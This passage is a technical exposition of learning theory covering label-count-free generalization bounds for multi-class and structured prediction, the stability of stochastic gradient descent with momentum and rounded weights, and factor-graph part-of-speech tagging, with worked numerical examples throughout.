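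The over-counting also distorts training. If the correct label scores highest on one example, but 1,000 other labels each score only 0.5 below it, the hinge losses sum to 500. If a single wrong label scores 3 above the correct one on another example, the loss is 4. The training objective then penalises the correct prediction 125 times as heavily as the error. Zhang considered this a serious flaw of the method.

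Replacing the sum by its largest term, as Crammer and Singer did in 2001, gives the margin loss with ρ = 1 and a task loss of 1 for every wrong label. This removes the over-counting, but like the sum of hinges, the method can be inconsistent, meaning that its error rate may not approach the lowest possible one even with unlimited data. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, established conditions that guarantee consistency. The margin loss can fail, for example, when an input has label A with probability 0.4 and labels B and C with probability 0.3 each. If A's score exceeds each of the other two by t, with t between 0 and 1, the expected margin loss is 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t. This is lowest at t = 0, where all three labels tie, although A is the best answer. Cross-entropy is lowest when the three softmax probabilities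 are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which ranks A first.

### A soft maximum and the softmax gradient

Zhang's remedy was a loss that lies between the two:

L = (1/p) ln(1 + Σ_{c≠y} exp(p(γ − lead over c))),

where γ is a margin and p > 0 sets how closely the formula approximates a maximum. With γ = 0 and p = 1 it is softmax cross-entropy, and adding the squared-norm penalty gives what language researchers called the maximum-entropy method with a Gaussian prior. With γ = 1 and growing p it approaches the margin loss. For the handwritten 3 that leads "8" by 0.8 and "1" by 3, the loss with γ = 1 is 0.857 at p = 1, 0.213 at p = 10 and 0.200 at p = 100, and the margin loss is 0.2.

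The gradient explains why K drops out. Differentiating L gives

∇L = −Σ_{c≠y} q_c (Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,c)),

where q_c is the exponential term for c divided by 1 plus the sum of all such terms. In the softmax case q_c is the model's probability for the wrong label c. The q_c add up to 1 − e^(−pL), which is always below 1. The gradient is therefore minus a weighted average of feature differences, scaled down by that factor. No difference is longer than M, so

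‖∇L‖ ≤ M(1 − e^(−pL)) ≤ M.

Adding labels spreads the same total weight over more differences, whereas in the sum of hinges each violated margin adds a weight of 1. In the softmax version of the digit example, the right label has probability 0.67, so the gradient norm is at most 0.33M.

The lemma now gives the theorem. Removing example k moves the weights by at most M(1 − e^(−pL))/(λn), where L is the loss on that example at w, and this raises the loss there by at most M times as much. Averaging over the examples, and using the fact that 1 − e^(−pL) is a concave function of L, Zhang obtained

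E R(ŵ) ≤ Q + (M²/(λn))(1 − e^(−pQ)),

where ŵ is the predictor trained on n examples and Q is the lowest value, over all u, of R(u) + λn‖u‖²/(2(n + 1)). The same loss L now measures the risk on both sides.

The second term is at most M²/(λn). With M = 2, B = 10, a million examples and λ = 0.00028, the bound is 0.028 above the risk of the reference predictor. The earlier figure was 0.04 because it was based on replacing an example, which can move the weights twice as far as removing one. The factor in brackets reduces the second term when the loss is small. Suppose a predictor of norm 10 classifies the ten digits with an expected cross-entropy of 0.05. With λ = 0.0001, Q is at most 0.055 and the second term is 0.002 instead of 0.04.

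K can still affect Q. The softmax loss of a predictor that scores all labels equally is ln K. For 100,000 tokens that is far below the 99,999 of the sum of hinges, but for 10^90 sentences it is 207. A larger p removes this cost too. With γ = 1, the loss L exceeds the margin loss by at most (ln K)/p, so p = 210,000 brings the difference below 0.001 even for 10^90 sentences, and the penalty stays below M²/(λn) for every p. Letting p grow without limit, Zhang obtained, for any finite K, a bound for the margin loss itself:

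E R(ŵ) ≤ min over u of [R(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖²] + M²/(λn).

In 2021 Mustafa and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs were the first bounds for structured prediction that do not depend on the number of labels. They cited Zhang's paper on consistency but not this one.

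## Bounds that cover every predictor in a class, 2002 to 2021

Zhang's bounds and the stability theorem each describe one training method. After 2002, most theorists who worked on multi-class learning went back to uniform convergence, which gives bounds that cover a whole class of predictors. Such bounds apply to any training method, including one that stops early or minimises a non-convex loss. The difficulty was their dependence on K, which is again the size of the whole label set. The first bounds grew like K², and reducing that to a logarithm took fifteen years.

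### How well a class can fit coin flips

The main tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Flip a fair coin for each of the n examples, and let σᵢ be +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity of a class F on the sample is

ℜ(F) = E [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where "sup" means the largest value over the class and E averages over the coins. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the coins average out. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample matches any sequence of flips, so its complexity is 1.

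The swap argument from the stability proof connects this quantity to the gap. Take n fresh examples zᵢ′. The largest gap in the class is, on average, at most the expected value of

sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [f(zᵢ′) − f(zᵢ)].

Exchanging zᵢ and zᵢ′ reverses the sign of one term and leaves the expectation unchanged, so we can attach a random sign σᵢ to every term. The sum then splits into two parts, and each contributes at most the expected complexity. For losses between 0 and 1 the largest gap also rarely strays far from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every predictor in the class has a population risk of at most

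empirical risk + 2ℜ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

with ℜ(F) averaged over samples. For a million examples and δ = 1%, the last term is 0.0015.

For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B and ‖x‖ ≤ κ, the best w for a given set of flips points along Σσᵢxᵢ, so the complexity is B/n times the expected length of that sum. The expected squared length is at most nκ² because the cross terms average to zero, so the complexity is at most κB/√n, or 0.01 for the running values. By the contraction inequality, applying an L-Lipschitz function to the outputs multiplies the complexity by at most L.

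With two labels, the margin loss, capped at 1, depends only on the lead w·(Ψ(x,y) − Ψ(x,c)). The feature difference has norm at most 2κ and the loss has slope at most 1/ρ, so the complexity is at most 2κB/(ρ√n) = 0.02. The gap is then at most about 0.04 for all predictors of norm 10 simultaneously. With more labels, the loss contains a maximum over K − 1 rivals, so the contraction inequality for functions of one number no longer applies.

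### From the square of K to its square root

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, proved a margin bound for any number of labels. The complexity term is

(8K(2K − 1)/ρ) × the Rademacher complexity of the single-label score functions.

The proof splits the data by true label and adds up K separate complexities, which gives one factor of K. It also bounds the complexity of a maximum by a sum over the functions inside it, which gives the factor 2K − 1. With one weight vector per class, the running values give a bound of 1.6 billion on an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

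Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-class SVMs*, credit Kuznetsov, Mohri and Syed with reducing the bound's growth in the number of labels K from quadratic to linear. Kuznetsov and colleagues replaced the margin with a version in which the best competing score does not depend on the true label, so the two contributions to the bound add instead of multiplying. Lei and colleagues quote a linear bound with the factor 4K/ρ, which is 4,000 when K/ρ is 1,000.

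The remaining slack came from bounding the maximum over classes by a sum. If the norm of all the weights together is at most B = 10 and one class vector has norm 10, all the others must be zero. The sum drops this coupling and allows each of the 100,000 class vectors a norm of 10 at the same time, for a total norm of about 3,160. Lei and colleagues kept the coupling by using a variant of Rademacher complexity that replaces the coin flips with normally distributed numbers. Slepian's lemma, a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, then removes the maximum without separating the classes. The resulting bound grows like √K when the ordinary norm is limited. It grows only logarithmically when the limit is on a norm close to the sum of the lengths of the class vectors, which is a tighter restriction. For example, a predictor whose 100,000 class vectors all have length 0.032 has ordinary norm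 10, but the lengths add up to about 3,160.

Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, obtained a similar result with coin flips alone. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the vector of scores, measured by Euclidean length, then

E sup Σᵢ σᵢ loss(scores at xᵢ) ≤ √2·L·E sup Σᵢ Σ_y σ_{iy} (score of y at xᵢ).

The right side has one random sign for every pair of an example and a label. For linear scores, the supremum is B times the length of a sum of nK randomly signed feature vectors. That length is about κ√(nK), so dividing the supremum by n gives about κB√(K/n). The factor √K appears because the sum has nK independent signs, where the two-label case needed n.

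Cortes, Mohri and colleagues independently proved the same inequality in *Structured Prediction Theory Based on Factor Graph Complexity* (2016). Their margin bound for ordinary classification has the complexity term 4√2·κB√K/(ρ√n), which is about 18 for the running values.

For structured outputs, Cortes and colleagues replaced K with a much smaller quantity by assuming that the score of an output is a sum of local scores, each of which depends on only a few parts of the output. A 30-word sentence over a vocabulary of 1,000, with one local score for each pair of neighbouring words, has 29 local scores, each with a million possible word pairs. The bound then contains 29 × √(10^6) = 29,000, where the plain version has √(10^90) = 10^45. The bound even allows an infinite label set, because only the size of the local pieces matters. But it still grows quickly as each local score covers more words.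 A local score over v neighbouring words has 1,000^v possible inputs, so each additional word multiplies the square root by about 32.

### Measuring the change in the largest score

The Euclidean norm is a poor match for the margin loss. Let s and s′ be two vectors of K scores. A loss is ℓ2-Lipschitz with constant τ if

|loss(s) − loss(s′)| ≤ τ √( Σ_y (s_y − s′_y)² ),

and ℓ∞-Lipschitz with constant τ if

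|loss(s) − loss(s′)| ≤ τ max_y |s_y − s′_y|.

The second condition is stronger, because the largest change never exceeds the Euclidean length. If each of 100,000 scores changes by up to 0.001, the Euclidean length of the change can be about 0.32. The loss can then change by about 0.63 if its ℓ2 constant is 2, but by only 0.002 if its ℓ∞ constant is 2.

The margin loss satisfies the stronger condition with τ = 2/ρ, for the same reason that G is 2κ/ρ. If each score changes by at most Δ, the correct label's lead over any wrong label changes by at most 2Δ. Each wrong label's term therefore changes by at most 2Δ/ρ, and so does the largest of these terms. Flooring the result at zero or capping it at the largest task loss cannot increase the change.

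The constant 2 is the best possible. In the digit example, if the score of the "3" drops by 0.05 and that of the "8" rises by 0.05, the loss rises by 0.1, from 0.2 to 0.3, which is twice the largest score change. Softmax cross-entropy is also ℓ∞-Lipschitz with constant 2, because the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the K scores add up to at most 2.

This property alone does not remove the square root. Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, proved a contraction inequality for ℓ∞-Lipschitz losses whose bound is about √K times the largest complexity of any single score. For K-means clustering, which groups points around K centres, this improves the dependence from K to √K, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For a classifier with a shared norm budget, the dependence is still √K. Wu, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained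 Generalization Analysis of Vector-valued Learning*, attribute this to the inequality not using the coupling among classes, which the early bounds also left out.

### One point per label

Lei, Dogan and colleagues (2017), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification*, used both properties to obtain a bound that grows logarithmically with the number of labels for the ordinary norm. Mustafa and colleagues extended the method to structured outputs in 2021. Both papers rely on covering numbers. The ℓ∞ covering number N(ε) of a class on a sample is the smallest number of reference vectors such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every sample point. For example, the constant functions with values between 0 and 1 have N(0.1) = 5, using the references 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The logarithm of N(ε) replaces the ln M in the union bound for a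 finite class, but nearly identical predictors count only once.

The proof by Mustafa and colleagues has four steps. They are simplest for a score without local pieces:

1. Replace each training input xᵢ by K points, the feature vectors Ψ(xᵢ,y) for every label y. The original sample had n = 10^6 examples, and the enlarged one has nK = 10^11 points.
2. Cover the linear functions w·v with ‖w‖ ≤ B on the enlarged sample, to accuracy ρε/2. Each reference vector now contains an approximate score for every label on every example.
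3. Insert those scores into the margin loss. No score is off by more than ρε/2, so by the 2/ρ property no loss is off by more than ε. A cover of the linear functions on nK points is therefore also a cover of the losses on n examples.
4. Apply a covering bound that Tong Zhang had proved for linear functions in 2002. On N points it gives ln N(ε) ≤ 36(κB/ε)² ln(2⌈4κB/ε + 2⌉N + 1).

Step 4 depends on the number of points only logarithmically, and not at all on the dimension of the feature vectors. Random projection gives some intuition for this. If we project w and the feature vectors onto a few random directions, any single dot product stays accurate except with a tiny probability. By the union bound, a number of directions proportional to the logarithm of the number of points is enough to keep all the dot products accurate.

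A standard inequality, Dudley's entropy integral, converts covers into complexity:

ℜ ≤ 4α + (12/√n) ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with ε running from α to 1.

After step 4, √(ln N(ε)) is 12κB/(ρε) times the square root of a logarithm. The integral of 1/ε from α = 1/n to 1 is ln n. Doubling the complexity gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor of norm at most B satisfies

R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 8/n + (288κB/(ρ√n)) · ln n · √(ln(2nK(8κBn/ρ + 3) + 1)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

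for the margin loss capped at 1. The constant 288 is the product of Dudley's 12, the 12 from the cover and the 2 from the swap argument.

For the running values the right side exceeds the training loss by about 265, although the loss never exceeds 1. With 10^10 labels the figure is 297, and with 10^90 it is 616. The table compares the complexity terms for one weight vector per class:

| Bound | Growth with K | K = 10 | K = 100,000 | K = 10^10 |
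|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko | K² | 15 | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| Linear bound quoted by Lei and colleagues in 2015 | K | 0.4 | 4,000 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Cortes and colleagues | √K | 0.18 | 18 | 5,700 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2017 | logarithmic | 103 | 170 | 268 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | logarithmic | 235 | 265 | 297 |

The logarithm of K accounts for little of the excess. Deleting K from the formula of Mustafa and colleagues lowers the result only from 265 to 228. The rest of the excess comes from the constant 288, from ln n, which is 13.8, and from the other terms inside the square root. For two labels the formula gives 230, whereas the direct calculation gave 0.04.

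The older square-root bound is therefore smaller up to about 25 million labels. With 100,000 labels, it falls below 1 at around 320 million examples, while the logarithmic bound of Mustafa and colleagues needs more than 400 billion. For a fixed dataset, the square-root bound is usually the better choice, even though it grows much faster with K. The logarithmic theorems are informative about how the gap scales with K, but they are not estimates of its size.

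### What the wider coverage buys

The stability bound from the previous decade, 2GB/√n = 0.04, is thousands of times smaller than 265. It is a weaker kind of statement, though, because it holds on average over training sets and only for exact minimisers of a regularised convex objective. The theorem of Mustafa and colleagues holds with high probability, and the confidence costs just 0.0015. It also allows the capped margin loss, which is not convex, and it does not matter how the algorithm found its weights as long as their norm is at most B. (The same paper has a second set of theorems, based on stability, that contain no K but hold only in expectation.)

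Lei and colleagues knew in 2015 that Zhang's bound did not contain the number of classes. They preferred their own partly because it covers general losses and is not tied to one regularised algorithm. They also objected that Zhang's bound increases with the margin while theirs decreases, but this is mostly due to how Zhang scaled the loss. For the margin loss used here, G is 2κ/ρ, so the stability bound also decreases as ρ grows.

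A class-wide bound normally requires B and ρ to be fixed before seeing the data. Cortes and colleagues note that making the bound hold for every margin between 0 and 1 adds only a term of about √(ln log₂(2/ρ)/n), which is 0.0014 at ρ = 0.01 with a million examples. The added term is larger when a neural network learns the features. In the bound of Mustafa and colleagues, it grows like √(p/n), where p is the number of network parameters, so the bound is vacuous for a network with more parameters than examples.

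Wu and colleagues brought the class-wide method closer to regularised training by considering only the predictors whose regularised risk is within some Λ of the minimum. Strong convexity keeps these within √(2Λ/λ) of the minimiser, so the class shrinks as Λ does. With high probability, the trained predictor's regularised risk then exceeds the minimum by at most order 1/(λn), up to powers of ln(nK). Balancing this bound against the penalty requires λ of order 1/√n, which brings the rate back to 1/√n. This proof also needs a convex loss.

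Mustafa and colleagues also relax the assumption that examples are independent. In their setting, documents are independent, but sentences within a document are weakly dependent. They cut each document into blocks of *a* sentences and use every other block, so that the blocks they keep are *a* sentences apart and nearly independent. This multiplies the complexity term by about √(2*a*). The dependence must also fade quickly with distance. They measure it with a mixing coefficient β(*a*), which is how much the earlier sentences change the probabilities of those at least *a* steps later. With 10,000 documents of 100 sentences, *a* = 5 and a failure probability of 1%, the complexity term grows by a factor of 3.2, and the theorem requires β(5) to be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

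## Stability of stochastic gradient descent, 2016 to 2026

The stability theorem for regularised risk minimisation assumes exact minimisation, but people who train large models mostly run stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from weights of zero, and at each step it draws one training example z at random and moves the weights a little way down the slope of that example's loss:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇ℓ(w_t, z).

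The step size is η. After T steps, the algorithm returns either the last weights or the average of all the weight vectors it visited. One pass over the data takes n steps. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this procedure is stable even if it stops far from a minimum.

### Two runs with the same random draws

Suppose we run SGD on two datasets that differ in one example, using the same random sequence of positions in both runs. The distance δ_t between the two weight vectors after t steps starts at zero. Each step has probability 1/n of using the differing example, in which case each run moves by at most ηG and the distance grows by at most 2ηG. Otherwise, both runs use the same example, but its gradient may differ because the two weight vectors may differ.

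Such a shared step cannot push the runs apart if the loss is convex and smooth. A function f is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The proof has four steps:

1. A β-smooth function stays below a parabola: f(v + d) ≤ f(v) + ∇f(v)·d + (β/2)‖d‖².
2. Fix w and let g(u) = f(u) − ∇f(w)·u. This function is convex and β-smooth, and its gradient is zero at w, so w is its minimum. Step 1 with d = −∇g(v)/β gives g(w) ≤ g(v) − ‖∇g(v)‖²/(2β).
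3. Write step 2 in terms of f, then add the same inequality with v and w exchanged. The result is (∇f(v) − ∇f(w))·(v − w) ≥ ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖²/β.
4. After a gradient step from both points, the squared distance is ‖v − w‖² − 2η(∇f(v) − ∇f(w))·(v − w) + η²‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖². By step 3 this is at most ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖², which does not exceed ‖v − w‖² as long as η ≤ 2/β.

On average, then, the distance grows by at most 2ηG/n per step, and after T steps it is at most 2GηT/n. Multiplying by G, as for regularised risk minimisation, gives

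ε ≤ 2G²ηT/n.

If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. The formula resembles the bound 2G²/(λn) for regularised risk minimisation, with ηT in place of 1/λ, so a short training run constrains the weights much as a penalty does.

Cross-entropy satisfies the assumptions with constants that do not depend on K. G is at most 2κ. The second derivative of the loss in any direction is the variance, under the model's probabilities, of the feature vectors' components in that direction. Those components lie between −κ and κ, so the variance is at most κ², and β = κ² = 1 for the running values. One pass over a million examples with η = 0.005 gives ε = 0.04. Returning the average of the weight vectors halves ε to 0.02, because the distance between two averages is at most the average of the distances.

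A penalty makes the bound independent of the training time. Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to every loss changes the step to w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇ℓ(w, z). On a shared example this is an ordinary gradient step of size η/(1 − ηλ), followed by shrinking everything by the factor 1 − ηλ. If that step size is at most 2/β, the distance shrinks by the same factor, so

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηλ) E δ_t + 2ηG/n.

By this inequality, the average distance never exceeds 2G/(λn), so ε is at most 2G²/(λn) after any number of steps. The bound for the exact minimiser is the same, 0.02 at λ = 0.0004. Hardt and colleagues' version projects the weights back onto a ball after each step, and its Lipschitz constant must also cover the slope of the penalty.

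### One pass without stability

For a single pass, an older argument gives a better result and does not use stability at all. Hardt and colleagues trace it to Nemirovski and Yudin. Let u be a reference predictor of norm at most B, and let g_t be the gradient that SGD uses at step t. Then

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² = ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t·(w_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

By convexity, g_t·(w_t − u) is at least the loss of w_t minus the loss of u on the current example. Adding up all T steps shows that the loss of SGD along the way, averaged over the steps, exceeds that of u by at most

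B²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Suppose SGD goes through the data only once. When it reaches example t, the weights w_t depend only on earlier examples, so the expected loss on example t is the population risk of w_t. Because the loss is convex, the guarantee also holds for the averaged weights. With η = B/(G√n), the expected excess risk is at most GB/√n, which is 0.02 for the running values with η = 0.005. Learning theorists call this argument online-to-batch conversion, because it turns a guarantee about losses on a stream of examples into one about new data. The bound holds for any convex Lipschitz loss, smooth or not, and does not contain K.

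The argument breaks down at the first repeated example, and in practice most people make several passes. With stability we can continue. If SGD draws its examples at random from the training set, the inequality above bounds the training loss of the averaged weights, and adding ε = G²ηT/n takes us to the population risk. With the best step size, the excess risk is at most

(GB/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

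The bound is 0.035 after one pass, 0.029 after ten, and never less than 0.028. Even after many passes it is weaker than the separate guarantee for a single pass, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer longer training. Hardt and colleagues point out one advantage of their bound, that it compares with the lowest training loss, whose expected value is at most the lowest population risk and may be well below it. They also proved a weaker bound for non-convex losses, which matters for neural networks.

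### Losses with kinks

The margin loss is not smooth, so a shared gradient step can move two runs further apart. For example, if the two-label loss is max(0, 1 − w) with a single weight w, and the two runs have reached 0.999 and 1.001, a shared step with η = 0.01 moves the first to 1.009 and leaves the second where it is. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.008.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how far this can go. Convexity alone still guarantees that (∇f(v) − ∇f(w))·(v − w) is at least zero. On a shared example the squared distance therefore grows by at most η²‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖², which is at most 4η²G². After T such steps the distance is at most 2Gη√T. If a run draws the differing example N times, and D is the largest distance reached, the full recurrence gives

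D² ≤ 4G²η²T + 4GηN·D,

and so D ≤ 2Gη√T + 4GηN. On average N is T/n, which yields

ε ≤ 2G²η√T + 4G²ηT/n.

The second term is the familiar one, up to a factor of two, and the first does not contain n. One pass with η = 0.005 gives ε of about 40, but the margin loss of a predictor of norm 10 is at most 21.

Bassily and colleagues also constructed a problem that reaches this rate. The loss of every ordinary example is max(0, w₁ − ν, w₂ − ν, …), with a tiny threshold ν, and one special example has a loss that pushes all the weights slightly upwards. SGD starts at zero, where the ordinary loss is flat, so without the special example it never moves. The first draw of the special example lifts every weight just above ν, and each ordinary example after that pushes one of the largest weights down by η. These moves are at right angles to one another, so after m of them the runs with and without the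 special example are about η√m apart. With η = 0.01, they are about 1 apart after 10,000 such steps. The problem needs about as many weights as steps, so it does not show that low-dimensional problems are this unstable.

The extra term is expensive in training time. To bring the training loss within order GB/√n of the reference, ηT has to be of order √n, and to keep the new term equally small, η√T has to be of order 1/√n. Together these force T to be of order n². The table shows the best excess-risk bound that the stability argument gives for the running values:

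| Passes | Smooth loss | Loss with kinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.07 |

A predictor with all weights zero has a margin loss of 1, so the entry for one pass is useless. Online-to-batch conversion gives a bound of 0.02 after one pass for either kind of loss.

Smoothing the maximum first gives a much smaller bound for the margin loss. Zhang's soft maximum with parameter p exceeds the margin loss by at most (ln K)/p and, by the variance argument above, is pκ²-smooth. The condition η ≤ 2/β then limits p to 2/η. The best step size for 100 passes is about 0.000035, which allows p = 56,000, and (ln K)/p is then 0.004 even for 10^90 sentences. The bound on the margin loss after 100 passes is therefore 0.032 instead of 0.40. Smoothing does reintroduce a dependence on ln K, because a larger label set needs a larger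 p and hence smaller steps and more of them.

The instability can also make predictions on new data much worse. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that for general convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded domain, the worst-case excess risk from the end of the second pass onwards is of order 1/(ηT) + η√T. With η of order 1/√n, the best choice for one pass, the excess risk can rise from order 1/√n to a constant after one more pass. In their construction, the weights encode the whole training set after the first pass, and the loss then moves them towards a vector that fits those examples but does badly on new ones. The number of weights in this example is proportional to n.

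They also proved that after one pass the training loss can exceed its minimum by order η√n, which is a constant for the usual step size, while the population risk is close to the best possible. The model then does worse on its training data than on new data. Stability gives no useful bound for the first pass because it bounds the gap between training loss and population risk in either direction, and that gap is large.

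The example from Vansover-Hager and colleagues relies on a loss for which uniform convergence fails. With two labels and weights of norm at most 10, no predictor has a population risk more than about 0.04 above its training loss, so SGD cannot overfit in this way while its training loss stays low. They leave open whether extra passes can still be harmful in such settings, and what the worst case is for smooth losses.

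### Replacing the gradient bound by the training loss

The bounds so far require a finite G. The squared error (w·x − y)²/2 has no finite G because its gradient grows with the error. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoided this requirement by using on-average model stability. This resembles on-average replace-one stability but measures the change in the weights instead of the change in the loss.

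The average helps because a smooth loss that is never negative has a small slope wherever it is small. A step of length ‖∇ℓ(w)‖/β down the slope lowers the loss by at least ‖∇ℓ(w)‖²/(2β), and the loss cannot drop below zero, so

‖∇ℓ(w)‖² ≤ 2βℓ(w).

In the coupling argument, the two runs diverge when they sample the differing example, and how far that step separates them now depends on the loss on that example. Averaged over all the examples, the distance between the runs after T steps is at most 2√(2β)/n times the sum of η√(R_S(w_t)) over those steps. In effect, √(2βR_S(w_t)) replaces G. With β = 1 and a training cross-entropy of 0.05, this factor is 0.32, compared with G = 2.

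Lei and Ying replace the second factor of G in the same way. If the root-mean-square distance between the weights is Δw, the generalization gap is at most

β(Δw)²/2 + √(2βR_S)·Δw,

where R_S is the expected training loss of the returned weights. For smooth convex losses, the resulting excess risk after about n steps is of order 1/√n. It improves to order 1/n if some predictor has zero risk, which uniform stability alone cannot deliver.

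Lei and Ying also analyzed losses that range from smooth to kinked. They assume that the gradient changes by at most a constant times the distance to the power α, so α = 1 means smooth and α = 0 allows kinks. Reaching an excess risk of order 1/√n takes about n steps if α is at least 1/2, and about n^((2−α)/(1+α)) steps otherwise, which rises to n² at α = 0. For two labels, raising the hinge to the power 1.5 gives α = 1/2, so slightly rounding the corner reduces the number of steps from about n² to about n. With more labels this is not enough, because the margin loss also has a kink wherever two wrong labels tie for the highest score among the wrong labels.

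A further result requires only the average loss over the training set to be convex. The loss of a single example may be non-convex, as happens when training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. Updates on examples that both training sets share can then push the two runs apart, but the effect is small on average over the random draws, and the 1/√n rate still holds for smooth Lipschitz losses.

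### Momentum

Most implementations of SGD add momentum. They keep a running sum m of past gradients, updating it by m ← μm + ∇ℓ(w, z) and moving the weights by −ηm. With μ = 0.9, each gradient is eventually counted with a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Hardt and colleagues suspected in 2016 that momentum might speed up training but harm generalization, and some later evidence supported this suspicion. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth convex problem on which the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent worsens exponentially with the number of steps, as Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) recount in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*.

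Lei and colleagues proved that the stochastic version with a fixed momentum μ is much more stable. They assume a nonnegative, convex and smooth loss but no bound on its slope, and their result holds for 0 ≤ μ < 1. The step size η has to be small, at most 0.0025 in the common variant due to Polyak when μ = 0.9 and β = 1. At a given η, momentum increases the on-average distance between the two runs by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^{3/2}, which is about 32 for μ = 0.9.

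Much of that factor comes from momentum's longer effective steps. If plain SGD uses ten times the step size and the training losses are equal, the two methods' distance bounds differ by a factor of 4.9 after one pass and 1.3 after a hundred. The excess risk is again of order 1/√n if training lasts at least about n/(1 − μ) steps, or ten passes for μ = 0.9. In this theory, momentum therefore does little harm but has no demonstrated benefit.

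This does not contradict the exponential result, because Attia and Koren studied training with the full gradient, let μ approach 1 during training, and measured the worst case over datasets, whereas Lei and colleagues average over datasets.

### Rounded weights

Every bound above treats the weights as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, studied weights that are multiples of a grid spacing Δ, with every update rounded to the grid. They assume convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses, for which exact SGD has ε of order ηT/n.

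Rounding to the nearest grid point does the most harm to full-batch gradient descent, which uses the average gradient of all n examples at each step. Suppose a model has one weight, the gradients of half the examples would each increase it by the grid spacing Δ, and the gradients of the other half are zero. The average update is Δ/2, which is a tie that rounds to 0, so the weight never moves. If one more example has the nonzero gradient, every update rounds to Δ, and the weight reaches TΔ after T steps. Uniform stability is then of order T, however large n is. Random data comes this close to a tie with probability of order 1/√n, just as n coin flips come this close to an even split, and the generalization gap itself is of order T/√n in the worst case.

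SGD uses one example at a time, so replacing an example directly affects only the updates that use it. With one weight, ε is at most (2ηG + Δ)GT/n, which is close to the bound without rounding when the grid is fine. With two or more weights, rounding each coordinate separately can increase the distance between the two runs even on steps that use the same example, and the bound becomes 8ηG²T²/n for runs of up to one pass. Shin and Park proved that the growth with T² is unavoidable. For η = 0.005 and a million examples, the bound exceeds 1 after 2,500 steps.

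Many systems instead round up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. This keeps small updates from vanishing, as any update below Δ/2 does under rounding to the nearest point. However, the bound on the distance between the runs gains a term that grows like d^{1/4}, where d is the number of weights, and Shin and Park give an example in which the generalization gap grows at that rate after a single step. With one weight vector per class, d is the number of features times K, so going from 10 labels to 100,000 multiplies that term by ten. Their worst-case example is not a classification problem, so cross-entropy or the margin loss might avoid this growth. The model also leaves out the common low-precision practice of rounding the weights only to compute predictions and applying updates to a high-precision copy.

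## Structured output prediction without the label count, 2021

The stability theorems for regularised risk minimisation and SGD do not restrict what a label can be, so a label can be a whole sequence or tree. Mustafa and colleagues worked out this case in 2021, and their stability bounds do not contain K, the number of labels. The same paper contains their class-wide bound, which is about 265 for the running values.

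### Tagging a sentence with a factor graph

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word of a sentence a tag such as noun or verb, and the label is the whole sequence of tags. With 45 tags, a 20-word sentence has 45^20, or about 10^33, possible labels. A program cannot score them one by one, but it does not have to if the score is a sum of local scores.

A factor graph records which parts of the output each local score depends on. It has one variable node for each part, here one per word, and one factor node for each local score. An edge connects a factor to every variable that its score depends on. The score of label y for input x is then

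h(x,y) = Σ_f h_f(x, y_f),

where y_f is the part of y that factor f touches. In the formulation of Cortes and colleagues, the graph may differ from one example to the next, because sentences differ in length.

Take the sentence "the dogs bark", the three tags determiner, noun and verb, and one factor for each pair of neighbouring words. Any pair of tags missing from this table scores 0:

| Words | Tags | Local score |
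|---|---|---|
| the dogs | determiner, noun | 3 |
| the dogs | noun, verb | 2 |
| the dogs | determiner, verb | 1 |
| dogs bark | noun, verb | 2 |
| dogs bark | noun, noun | 1.8 |
| dogs bark | verb, noun | 1 |

The search finds the best of the 27 sequences by adding, for each possible tag of "dogs", the best score on its left to the best score on its right. Noun gives 3 + 2 = 5, verb gives 2 + 1 = 3, and determiner gives 0, so the best sequence is determiner–noun–verb. The search uses 18 local scores. For a 20-word sentence with 45 tags, it uses 19 × 45² = 38,475 local scores instead of scoring each of the roughly 10^33 sequences.

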